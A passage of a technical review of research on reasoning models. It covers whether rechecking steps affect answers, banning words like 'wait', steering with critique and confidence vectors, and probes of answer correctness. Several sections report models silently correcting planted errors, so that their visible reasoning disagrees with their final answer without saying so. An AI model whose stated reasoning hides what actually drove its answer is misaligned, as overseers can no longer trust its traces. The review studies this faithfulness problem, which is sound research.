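A recheck that leaves the answer alone might still have influenced the model. Zhao and colleagues test for this by altering the sentence and seeing whether the model's answer moves. They add a small random amount, between −3 and 3, to the numbers in a sentence, or delete the sentence if it has no numbers, and then force an answer on the spot. They do this twice, once with the earlier text intact and once with the numbers in the earlier text altered as well:

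$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big| + \big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

Here y* is the answer the model gives after the full trace, s is the sentence, C is the text before it, and a prime marks the altered version. The score is called the true-thinking score.

The second half of the score, measured with the earlier work corrupted, matters most for checks. Suppose the earlier work already settles the answer, so the probability of y* is 0.98 with a correct check and 0.96 with an altered one. This difference of 0.02 suggests that the check does almost nothing. But if the earlier work is corrupted, the probability might be 0.60 with the correct check and 0.10 with the altered one, a difference of 0.50. The check can therefore rescue the answer when the earlier work contains an error, and its score is 0.26, the average of the two differences.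 If both differences were zero, the score would be zero and the step would count as decorative.

Zhao and colleagues treat steps scoring 0.005 or less as having almost no effect. On the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of steps scored that low for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one problem about an octagon, the model had reached 4.14 inches and wrote, "Wait, but let me compute" the expression more accurately. It got 4.1421356 and again rounded it to 4.14. Every sentence of that passage scored below 0.005. Influential steps were rare and scattered, and in the distilled Qwen-7B on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

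Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of its steps and had it answer from the rest. Such steps are at least redundant for the final answer, but it is harder to say whether they are decorative, meaning written for show. The score relies on forcing an early answer, so it misses effects that come through later text, which counterfactual importance would catch. It also doesn't distinguish a model that ignored an altered number from one that noticed the mistake and silently corrected it.

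In one of their experiments, they gathered cases in which the model had written a correct check but still followed corrupted earlier steps to a wrong answer. They then added a steering vector, built from the difference between high-scoring and zero-scoring steps, to the tokens of the check. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in up to 51% of these cases, so in those the text already contained what the model needed but had not been using. The vector also worked on datasets other than the one it came from, and it increased attention to the steered sentence.

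### Banning the word "wait"

If most rechecks do so little, a model should do about as well without them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested this by making 17 words, among them "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "again", practically impossible to generate. Three models trained by imitation followed by reinforcement learning gave these results:

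| Model | 2024 AIME, normal → banned | 2025 AIME, normal → banned | Change in length, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −16%, −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −26%, −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −16%, −14% |

Each AIME score comes from five runs on 30 problems, so a difference of two points is three attempts out of 150. The differences are too small to show whether the ban helps or hurts, but they rule out a large drop in score.

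Banning these words removes only some of the checking. On one competition problem, the unrestricted Qwen3-32B worked through essentially the same algebra five times. With the words banned, it made the two checks a careful student would make, rejecting a false root and substituting its solution into both original equations.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a list of reflection markers, including "wait" and even "I" and "we", in two distilled Qwen models. Most responses from the 7-billion-parameter model still contained verification. On one grade-school problem, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the question and changed its answer from 170 to 350. On a set of hard general tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% normally, 66.0% with the markers banned, and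 61.5% with an arbitrary list of ordinary words banned instead. Asking the model in the prompt to avoid the markers worked badly, and sometimes "wait" became more frequent.

Small distilled models may depend more on the banned words. Under the ban, the distilled Qwen3 models that Wang and colleagues tested, from 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 12 points on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation, but these models are also smaller than Qwen3-32B, which could explain the drop too. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the ban raised the distilled 7B model's score on the 2024 AIME from 21.6% to 23.4% and lowered the 1.5B model's from 15.1% to 10.1%. However, they cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, which favors any change that shortens traces. A fairer test would apply the ban to QwQ-32B and the distilled R1 model of the same size, since both started from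 Qwen2.5-32B.

Steering can reduce reflection without blocking particular words. *ReflCtrl* (2025) steers only at the ends of reasoning steps and reports up to 43.2% fewer reasoning tokens with accuracy preserved. Extra checking can still help, though. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took traces that two models had written for olympiad problems with a long additional context in the prompt, and appended "Wait, let's check everything again." Accuracy rose for both models, and rose more when the additional context was removed.

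### How the results fit together

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the papers measure different things. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is sure of 60 answers from the start and rechecks each of them once, and it is unsure of the other 40 and rechecks each of them five times. Of its 260 rechecks, 200 are on questions where it was unsure, so a recheck is decent evidence of uncertainty. If three rechecks each fix a wrong answer, accuracy rises by three points, in line with what Kang and colleagues measured, even though only about 1% of the rechecks corrected anything.

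Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The First Impression Problem* that a model doubts its answers, even though most are right, because it has a guess before it starts reasoning and keeps rechecking when the reasoned answer disagrees with that guess. They forced 64 immediate answers per question and measured how far these were from the final one. In R1, QwQ-32B and the distilled Qwen-14B, traces in the half with more disagreement were 21% to 43% longer on the three datasets in the main results. The reasoning up to the first answer was about the same length regardless of the disagreement, so the difficulty of the questions is not the obvious explanation.

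They also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the distilled model had produced its first answer. The text after that point shrank by 31% to 53%, and accuracy stayed about the same. Deleting the question also removes the conditions a good check would use, so the guess may not explain all of the shortening. If the account is right, the doubt is real but usually mistaken. On the 2024 AIME the immediate guesses were right at most 3% of the time, so a model that rechecks because of them will mostly confirm its reasoned answer.

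A check can be useful even when it only confirms an answer. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, passing the earlier check, which accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, raises that chance to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or 91%. The answer stays the same, but the model has a better reason to stop, and repeatedly proposing the same answer may contribute to that decision. The check adds nothing if it just repeats the original working, including any mistakes. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the verification that R1 and QwQ write after their first answer largely repeats earlier reasoning. The position of a "wait" may also matter. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), a "wait" written before the answer's probability jumps tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning, while one written afterward tends to introduce a double-check.

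To tell genuine rechecking from decorative rechecking, an experiment would have to compare right and wrong first answers in which the model is equally confident. Researchers could sample many traces per problem, stop each at its first proposed answer, and use a probe of the model's confidence to match right answers with wrong ones. From each stopping point, they would let the model continue freely in some runs and force it to answer in others, using the probe to track confidence in the free runs. If rechecking reflects a change of mind, confidence should fall during the recheck when the first answer is wrong, and the free runs should end correctly more often than the forced ones. If rechecking serves to confirm the first answer, confidence should rise after right answers and stay the same or fall after wrong ones, even if few answers change. If it is decorative, confidence and answers should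 stay the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into correct working and let the final version of OLMo-3 RL-Zero continue from there. "Wait" appeared within two sentences 73.7% of the time after an error and 25.4% of the time after correct working. This suggests that the model writes "Wait" partly in response to mistakes, but the test did not show whether it went on to fix them.

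## Errors that are corrected without being mentioned

A model can also correct a mistake without writing "wait" or otherwise mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into reasoning traces and compared the conclusion a model reached in its thinking section with the answer it gave afterward. They often found a wrong conclusion followed by a right answer. They attribute this to a hidden ability to detect errors, which they call critique, and claim to have found a direction in the activations that controls it.

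### A wrong trace and a right answer

For each question, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a reasoning trace, inserted a mistake at the earliest plausible calculation, and stopped there. The researchers put this text at the start of the thinking section of the model being studied and let that model continue.

In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text gives 3 + 4 as 6. The distilled Qwen-32B continued from this error, found 10 eggs left and concluded that Janet makes $20. Then it closed its thinking section and wrote a step-by-step answer in which 3 + 4 is 7, nine eggs are left and Janet makes $18. It never mentioned that the two results differ.

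The study used three distilled R1 models, trained by imitation alone, and Qwen3-4B. If Qwen3-4B learned to reason from larger Qwen3 models, none of the four was trained directly with reinforcement learning.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the distilled models silently corrected a wrong conclusion, giving the right answer without mentioning the error, 55% to 77% of the time. They corrected the error openly in the trace in under 6% of cases. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the rate of silent correction fell to between 41% and 58%. Qwen3-4B corrected errors openly more often than silently. On GSM8K, it corrected 42.7% openly and 20.1% silently. On MATH-500, it corrected 81.9% openly, and the paper gives two figures for silent corrections, 10.8% in the text and 5.8% in an appendix table.

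Silent correction is much rarer without planted errors. The four models repaired 5% to 11% of their wrong GSM8K traces, compared with at least 35% after a planted error. The distilled Llama-8B's traces ended wrong on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and it recovered on 1.9% of problems, or about one in nine of the wrong traces. For every other combination of model and benchmark, the recovery rate was 0.5% of all problems or less, partly because most traces were right to begin with.

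Phan and colleagues conclude that models do not use their critique ability on ordinary traces. A simpler explanation is that a model's own errors occur mostly on problems it finds hard, while GPT-5 planted errors in every problem, including the many that the model can easily solve. In *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe a natural error in the distilled Qwen-1.5B, which had to simplify an expression to 6r² − 4r − 24. Both its trace and its answer omitted the −24. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also fits this pattern. It looked for silent corrections without planting errors and found them only where the model had probably seen the question in training.

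### Remembering the answer or solving the problem again

A model can silently correct an error without detecting it if it has memorized the benchmark's answers, or if it ignores the trace and solves the problem again in the answer section. Phan and colleagues tested both explanations. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems that each model answered correctly after a wrong trace.

| Model | Planted error | New problems | Question hidden | Answer must refer to the trace | Thinking ended right after the error |
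|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

GPT-5 wrote the new problems by changing the names, numbers and setting of each GSM8K question while keeping its structure. For example, the eggs became oranges and the answer became $16. Silent correction was about as common on the new problems as on the originals, or more common, which is good evidence that memorized answers don't explain it.

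The evidence that the model does not solve the problem again is much weaker. Phan and colleagues rely mainly on the test that hides the question and leaves the model only the corrupted trace. But the trace restates the question, so the model can still solve the problem from it. In the egg problem, the trace contains the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for muffins and the $2 price. The test shows that the model does not need the original wording, although the drop of 7 to 15 points shows that the wording helps.

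In another test, the answer had to begin "Based on my thinking above". The distilled Qwen-32B wrote those words and then calculated 3 + 4 = 7 as before. On MATH-500, this opening cut silent corrections from 58.2% to 32.6% in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 53.8% to 32.2% in the 32-billion-parameter model, though Phan and colleagues describe its effect as slight.

On the unaltered egg problem, the distilled Qwen-32B worked through the solution again in its answer section, including 3 + 4 = 7, even though its error-free trace had already reached $18. It redoes the sum whether or not the trace contains an error, so the new sum would replace a wrong number even if the model had never noticed it. The last column of the table supports this explanation. When the thinking section ended right after the planted error, the answer section had to do nearly all the calculation, and the models were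 right 67% to 81% of the time.

If the correction comes from redoing the work, a model that must answer at once should repeat the trace's mistake more often. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test by inserting an unsupported conclusion at the end of a trace. On GPQA, the distilled Qwen-7B followed that conclusion 23% of the time when it could explain its answer first and 77% when it had to answer at once, compared with 17% and 40% for the distilled Qwen-32B. The test used multiple-choice questions rather than planted sums, but the result suggests that much of the correction happens while the model writes the answer.

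Xiong and colleagues also tested a model that other developers had trained from the distilled Qwen-32B using reinforcement learning. It followed altered conclusions less often than the distilled model did, 30% versus 41% of the time on GPQA and 50% versus 82% on a set of factual questions. Reinforcement learning may therefore make the answer section depend less on the trace.

The answer section still depends partly on the trace. Zhang and colleagues gave distilled R1 models pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has five or six sides and whether a hexagon does. When they replaced the activations of one decisive token in the trace with those from the other question, the answer moved up to about halfway toward the other option. In the egg problem, the model most likely took the facts and the order of steps from the trace and redid the arithmetic.

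Models without reasoning training also correct errors silently. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed one number in each model's own correct working and recorded silent corrections in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 70B. Their work came before that of Phan and colleagues, who believe they are the first to document silent correction. When the wrong number appeared twice, GPT-4 corrected it openly much less often, while its silent corrections fell less. Yee and colleagues infer that the two kinds of correction have different mechanisms. Phan's team adds that the thinking section can follow the error while the answer does not.

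Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary chat model, on GSM8K questions it had answered correctly. They put an error into one step of its reasoning and had it continue the same chain, with no separate answer section. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error 94.5% of the time, corrected it openly 1.6% of the time and followed it 3.9% of the time. The split between silent and open correction depends heavily on the instructions given to the model that labels the results, but the rate of following the error does not. On harder reasoning tasks, Gemma followed the error 40.9% of the time, as one would expect if silent correction depends on being able to redo the step.

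### Building the critique vector

Phan and colleagues looked for the hidden ability in the activations using the difference of means. On 1,000 GSM8K training questions, they paired runs in which the model silently corrected a planted error with ordinary runs in which both the trace and the answer were right. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer section. At each layer, they then subtracted the average for the ordinary runs from the average for the corrected runs to get the critique vector.

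The logit lens links this vector to words of disagreement. In Qwen3-4B, its top words at layer 29 include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". In the distilled Qwen-32B, at layer 57, they include "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase for "but actually". The answers in the paper's examples contain no such words, so the activations seem to reflect a conflict with the trace. But most of the tokens in the average come after the model has started writing numbers that differ from the trace. The vector may therefore reflect a conflict created by the new calculation, rather than an error detection that led the model to recalculate.

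### What the probe detects

A probe trained to separate corrected runs from ordinary ones scored between 0.996 and 1.000 at the best layer of each model. Phan and colleagues take this as a sign that hidden correction corresponds to a single direction. But all of the corrected runs and none of the ordinary ones follow a corrupted trace, so the probe could score perfectly by detecting the corruption.

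Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the trace contains an error and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the model is correcting the error and 0 if not. A clean run is then (0, 0), a corrected run is (1, 1), and a run in which the model follows the error to a wrong answer is (1, 0). Subtracting the clean run from the corrected run gives (1, 1), which mixes the presence of the error with its correction. Subtracting the uncorrected run from the corrected run gives (0, 1), which represents only the correction.

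The researchers address this objection in an appendix. They first applied the original probe to runs in which the model had followed the planted error to a wrong answer. The probe classified 64% to 68% of these runs as corrected, compared with about 99% or more of the runs in which the model had corrected the error. They argue that 64% to 68% is close to the 50% of a random classifier, so the probe must be detecting more than corruption.

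The probe is probably detecting something more than corruption, but 50% is the wrong comparison. A probe for correction should group nearly all the uncorrected runs with the clean ones, and this probe classifies about two-thirds of them as corrected. Corruption therefore seems to account for much of its score. The results were better for the two larger models with the question hidden, where the probe classified 46% and 34% of the uncorrected runs as corrected.

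They then trained a new probe to separate corrected from uncorrected runs, all of which contained planted errors. It scored 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH-500. This is a much fairer comparison, because the presence of a planted error can't explain the difference in activations. But the corrected runs also end in right answers and the uncorrected runs in wrong ones, and the probe uses activations from the answer section. It may therefore be detecting a right answer, or an answer that disagrees with the trace. Probing the end of the thinking section, before the model starts writing its answer, would show whether the activations already contain the information needed to correct the error.

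The new probe also doesn't change the critique vector, which still comes from corrected and clean runs. The direction used in the steering experiments below may therefore partly represent the presence of an error in the trace.

### Steering with the critique vector

Phan and colleagues added or subtracted the vector at one layer in each model, the layer where accuracy differed most between adding and subtracting it. They first gave the models worked solutions and asked which step, if any, was wrong. In one example, a solution gives 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. The distilled Qwen-32B checked the sum and accepted it, but with the vector added, it got 29 and found the mistake.

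On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human-marked errors, adding the vector raised overall accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. On BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers a wider range of reasoning, the gains were 1.3 to 7.3 points and the losses 1.7 to 5.1. The effects are small, but all 16 are in the expected direction.

As a control, the team steered with the model's encoding of the word "wrong". Some of the effects were as large as the critique vector's, but they had no consistent direction. Subtracting the word's encoding lowered the distilled Llama-8B's score on BIG-Bench Mistake by 5.0 points and raised the distilled Qwen-32B's by 3.7. The evidence for the critique vector therefore comes more from the consistency of its effects than from their size. A vector built from uncorrected and clean runs would be a stricter control,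 because it would contain the corruption without the correction.

A model may also solve the problem again when it looks for an error in someone else's solution. Phan and colleagues noticed that strong models tended to do this on BIG-Bench Mistake, so they added an instruction not to. Such instructions may not be enough, since *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that models still tended to solve the question when told to only judge a given thought.

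Steering had its largest effects on the planted errors. Qwen3-4B answered 77% of the corrupted GSM8K problems correctly without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added and just over 50% with it subtracted. This was the easiest test for the vector, because it was built from errors of the same kind. The team also made the models think longer by appending "Wait" each time they were about to stop. Accuracy rose in every model and on every dataset, and adding the vector raised it further at each length.

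On ordinary problems, adding the vector did much less. Phan and colleagues report consistent gains, but only seven of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark improved, while seven stayed the same and two got slightly worse. The largest gain, 6.6 points for Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME, amounts to two problems out of 30. The unsteered Qwen3-4B also solved only 57.7% of GSM8K problems in the steering experiment, compared with 96% in the earlier experiment without planted errors. This gap is unexplained, since the different sampling settings are unlikely to account for 38 points.

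Attempts to correct models' own errors have been less successful. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe that predicted whether a trace by Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary chat model, had reached a wrong answer, with a score of 0.95. The model expressed almost the same confidence in its wrong traces as in its right ones (4.55 against 4.87 out of 5). Steering Qwen2.5-3B and the 7-billion-parameter version away from the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. Mixing in activations from a correct trace reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero at one setting. Asking the models to revise only their wrong answers raised accuracy by one point.

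Yuan and colleagues explain that a model revises its answer with the same flawed computation that produced it. A planted error is different because it comes from GPT-5, often on a problem that the model could solve. The critique vector may make a model more likely to recalculate a step, which helps when the model can do the calculation correctly.

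## Confidence and the decision to stop or reconsider

After reaching an answer, a reasoning model can end its trace or go back over the problem. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* tests the hypothesis that an internal estimate of confidence influences this choice. The paper studies three 32-billion-parameter models: Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3 Think, which were trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and the distilled Qwen-32B, which was trained by imitation alone.

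### Answer proposals

The team studied the models at the points where they made answer proposals. A sentence is an answer proposal if it contains a value for the answer and the model could plausibly settle on that value and finish within the next couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" counts, but "Maybe the answer is 12" and "Let me make sure 12 is correct" do not.

The questions came from three mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). A language model picked out the proposals in about 9,400 traces, and the researchers checked by hand that it had found the last proposal in each. On 60 traces the researchers had labeled themselves, about 89% of the model's picks were real proposals. It missed about a fifth of the proposals in mathematics and about a tenth in the multiple-choice questions.

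About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace, averaged over all traces. In traces with a single answer, OLMo-3 proposed it 8.6 times on average, Qwen3 6.0 times and the distilled model 4.7 times. Harder questions did not always lead to more repetition. Qwen3 proposed its single answer 7.0 times on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 4.1 times on GPQA's graduate-level ones. These figures exclude traces longer than 32,768 tokens, in which the models may have wavered most.

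The model followed a proposed answer with a backtracking word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" 52% to 62% of the time when that proposal was not its last, and less than 2% of the time when it was. The team therefore used the probability of such a word right after a proposal to measure whether the model was about to reopen its answer. Since most traces never change their answer, this mostly measures whether the model is about to recheck its answer, not whether it will change it.

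### The confidence and commitment directions

To estimate confidence, the team cut the trace after a proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". The rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\cdot P(d)$$

If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 8.4. To find the confidence direction, the researchers split the proposals at the median rating and took the difference between the mean activations of 100 high-rated and 100 low-rated ones, measured at the end of the added words. They built the commitment direction without ratings, by subtracting the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones.

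Within each model, the confidence direction hardly changed across the five benchmarks, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85. The proposals' ranking was also nearly the same with other rating scales.

The team then added or subtracted each direction at the last token before the model's next prediction. At the strength used here, the added vector was nearly always as long as the average activation at that layer. The table shows the average changes over 500 proposals not used to build the directions.

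| Model | Direction | Chance of a backtracking word, in points (subtracted / added) | Stated confidence, 0 to 9 (subtracted / added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 Think | confidence | +36 / −22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| OLMo-3 Think | commitment | +26 / −30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | confidence | +42 / −22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | commitment | +40 / −24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | confidence | +40 / −34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
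| Distilled Qwen-32B | commitment | +43 / −38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

The confidence and commitment directions affect backtracking about equally, although the team built the confidence direction only from ratings. Adding the confidence direction raises the rating by about one point on average, but many proposals already had ratings near the maximum of 9. Among low-rated proposals, it raises the rating by more than two points. The commitment direction changes the rating by less than one point, whatever the proposal's initial rating.

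The two directions are also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.122. This may be partly because they were measured at different tokens. Still, perpendicular directions can easily have the same effect on one output. Suppose the model's state is two numbers, x and y, and later layers make "wait" less likely as x + y grows but base the confidence rating on x alone. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) then lowers the chance of "wait" by the same amount, but only (1, 0) raises the rating. Other directions also change the chance of "wait", including a backtracking direction that another team took from Llama's base model.

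In OLMo-3, the logit lens associates the confidence direction with "flawless" and "perfected" at one end and "questionable" and "uncertain" at the other. It associates the commitment direction with "However" and "But" at one end and the start of the tag that closes the thinking section at the other. The commitment direction seems to affect the choice of the next word more directly, while the confidence direction seems to represent something more like a judgment that feeds into that choice.

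Two controls support this reading. In the first, the researchers built a third direction from proposals with a high or low probability of a backtracking word. It had the largest effect on that probability but little effect on the ratings, so the confidence direction is not just a prediction of the next word. In the second, they matched the two groups by position in the trace, because ratings tend to rise as a trace goes on and the confidence direction might only separate late proposals from early ones. The direction rebuilt from the matched groups kept 89% of the original effect on backtracking.

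### Effects on whole traces

Suppressing a "wait" does not necessarily make the model stop. The team took proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word and added the confidence direction at the last token. The probability of such a word fell by 48 to 71 percentage points, but the share of traces that ended within 128 tokens rose by only 10 to 26 points. Inserting a confident sentence into the trace, such as "Therefore, my final answer is 12", raised that share more, by 16 to 44 points, but lowered the probability of a backtracking word much less.

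In a longer test, the team let the models continue from each proposal and steered every new token. The changes in the table, in length and in the number of later proposals, are for runs where steering began at a proposal other than the last. The accuracy figures also include runs where it began at the last proposal.

| Model | Toward confidence: tokens | proposals | accuracy, points | Away from confidence: tokens | proposals | accuracy, points |
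|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 Think | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |

On average, steering toward confidence removed 1,323 tokens and 4.2 proposals, and steering away from it added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed little, partly because the team picked strengths that kept it close to its original level. Steering Qwen3 away from confidence at twice the chosen strength lowered accuracy by 41 points.

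Steering toward confidence also has a drawback that the averages don't show. The researchers looked at wrong proposals on problems where the model had proposed the right answer in at least one trace. Without steering, the models went on to reach the right answer in 16% or 17% of continuations. Steering toward confidence lowered that to between 11% and 15%, and steering away from it raised it to 18% or 19%. The differences are small, but they are all in the direction one would expect if some of the rechecking is useful.

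Users can't know in advance where the proposals will come, so the team also applied weak steering from the first token. Traces became 8% to 20% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. OLMo-3's score on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, a difference of six correct attempts out of 120. When the team started steering only after the model had written 5,000 tokens, most of the accuracy loss disappeared, but so did about half or more of the reduction in length. Confidence early in a trace may keep the model from dropping an approach it should abandon.

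### Probes for the correctness of an answer

A model's rating of an answer can be wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a model's activations indicate if the answer is correct. They used five R1 distilled models and QwQ-32B, which was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Each trace was split at paragraphs containing phrases such as "wait", "alternatively" or "verify", and Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the correct one. They then trained a small probe on the final layer's activation at the end of each piece to predict whether that piece's answer was correct.

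For the distilled Llama-8B, the probe scored 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles, where 0.5 is chance. The probe for the distilled Qwen-32B scored above 0.9 on AIME, though on only 104 answers to 25 problems. The predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate, differing from the actual share of right answers by less than 0.1 on average in most cases and by 0.14 in the worst. A probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on MATH but scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, so it had not learned a general signal of correctness.

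Zhang and colleagues report that the probe can predict whether an answer is correct before the model states it. The probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% accurate at its peak. But about 77% of the MATH answers they collected for training were right, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate. The score of 0.84 is better evidence because it does not depend on how many answers are right.

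They also found that a probe did much worse on an ordinary Llama chat model, and they suggest that training on long traces strengthens self-verification. The comparison covers one pair of models, and the chat model gave only one answer per problem. The probe that Yuan and colleagues trained on an ordinary Qwen chat model scored 0.95, so models can hold this information without reasoning training.

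Zhang's team then used the probe to stop the distilled Llama-8B on MATH as soon as it reached an answer with a predicted probability of being correct above 0.85. This saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and left accuracy unchanged. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't make full use of this information. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) offers similar evidence. It measures how far into a trace the correct answer first appears and finds many ineffective steps in over half of the samples. DeepScaleR and Qwen3-8B did not do substantially better than the distilled Qwen-1.5B, even though DeepScaleR has had more post-training than that model.

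Nwadike and colleagues object that the probe reads only the last layer, where the model has already finished most of the computation for its next word, and that Zhang's team never changed the activations to test whether the model uses the information. They add that MATH was public before developers trained these models, so a probe may partly detect remembered answers. The stopping experiment's 10,000-token limit is another concern, because 56.7% of the distilled Qwen-7B's traces were longer than that when Nwadike's team ran it on the 2025 AIME.

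Even a perfect probe of this kind would not be enough to decide when to stop. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out that the decision depends on two probabilities: the chance that the current answer is right and the chance that the final answer will be right if the model continues. If the current answer has a 70% chance and continuing would raise it to 80%, stopping makes a correct answer ten points less likely. If continuing would lower it to 65%, stopping makes a correct answer five points more likely. Zhang's probe estimates only the first probability. Probes that predict the final answer's correctness estimate only the second, which isn't enough on its own either.

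Zhou and colleagues let the distilled Qwen-1.5B continue reasoning from 379 places where it already had the right answer to a MATH-500 problem. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of a few problems. Accuracy could only fall in this test because every starting answer was right, so the loss has to be weighed against the wrong answers that more reasoning corrects. In six reasoning models, the answers in traces that were still running stayed the same or improved as the reasoning continued.

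### A signal of being on the right track

The confidence direction comes from asking the model about its answers. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a similar signal in Qwen3-8B without asking it anything. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule and subtracted the average activation before the rule was met from the average after it. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", for example, the rule is met at the dash.

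Jiang and colleagues call the result the value axis, after the reinforcement learning term for how much reward a model can expect from its current state. The axis separated the words before success from those after it with a score above 0.95 on 25 rules not used to build it. However, the words after success always come later in the paragraph, so the axis may partly encode position. The researchers acknowledge that it may include quirks of how they built it.

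They then had Qwen3-8B answer 455 AIME questions ten times each. Of the 4,550 traces, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait", "Actually" or "Hmm". These traces had lower average values on the axis than the others, even when the team compared stretches at the same distance from the start, and the value dropped sharply just before the backtracking phrase. Hard questions might cause both low values and more backtracking, but steering helps test whether the axis itself affects backtracking. Adding the axis made backtracking rarer and made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. Adding the axis also made the model less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether its solution was incorrect, so the steering doesn't simply favor that word. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts.

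These traces are short for a reasoning model. More than half of those without a backtracking phrase ended before 2,000 tokens, while Qwen3-32B averaged about 14,500 tokens on AIME 2026 in the Maryland team's runs. The result may therefore be better evidence about whether a model reconsiders at all than about repeated checks of the same answer.

The signal can also change for reasons unrelated to the problem. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "keyboard", and the value on that word rose. When they told the model to use the word in function and variable names, it wrote fewer comments and less code, just as it did when they steered it toward high value. If the same signal governs rechecking, a model might skip a check for similarly unrelated reasons.

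### Confidence without steering

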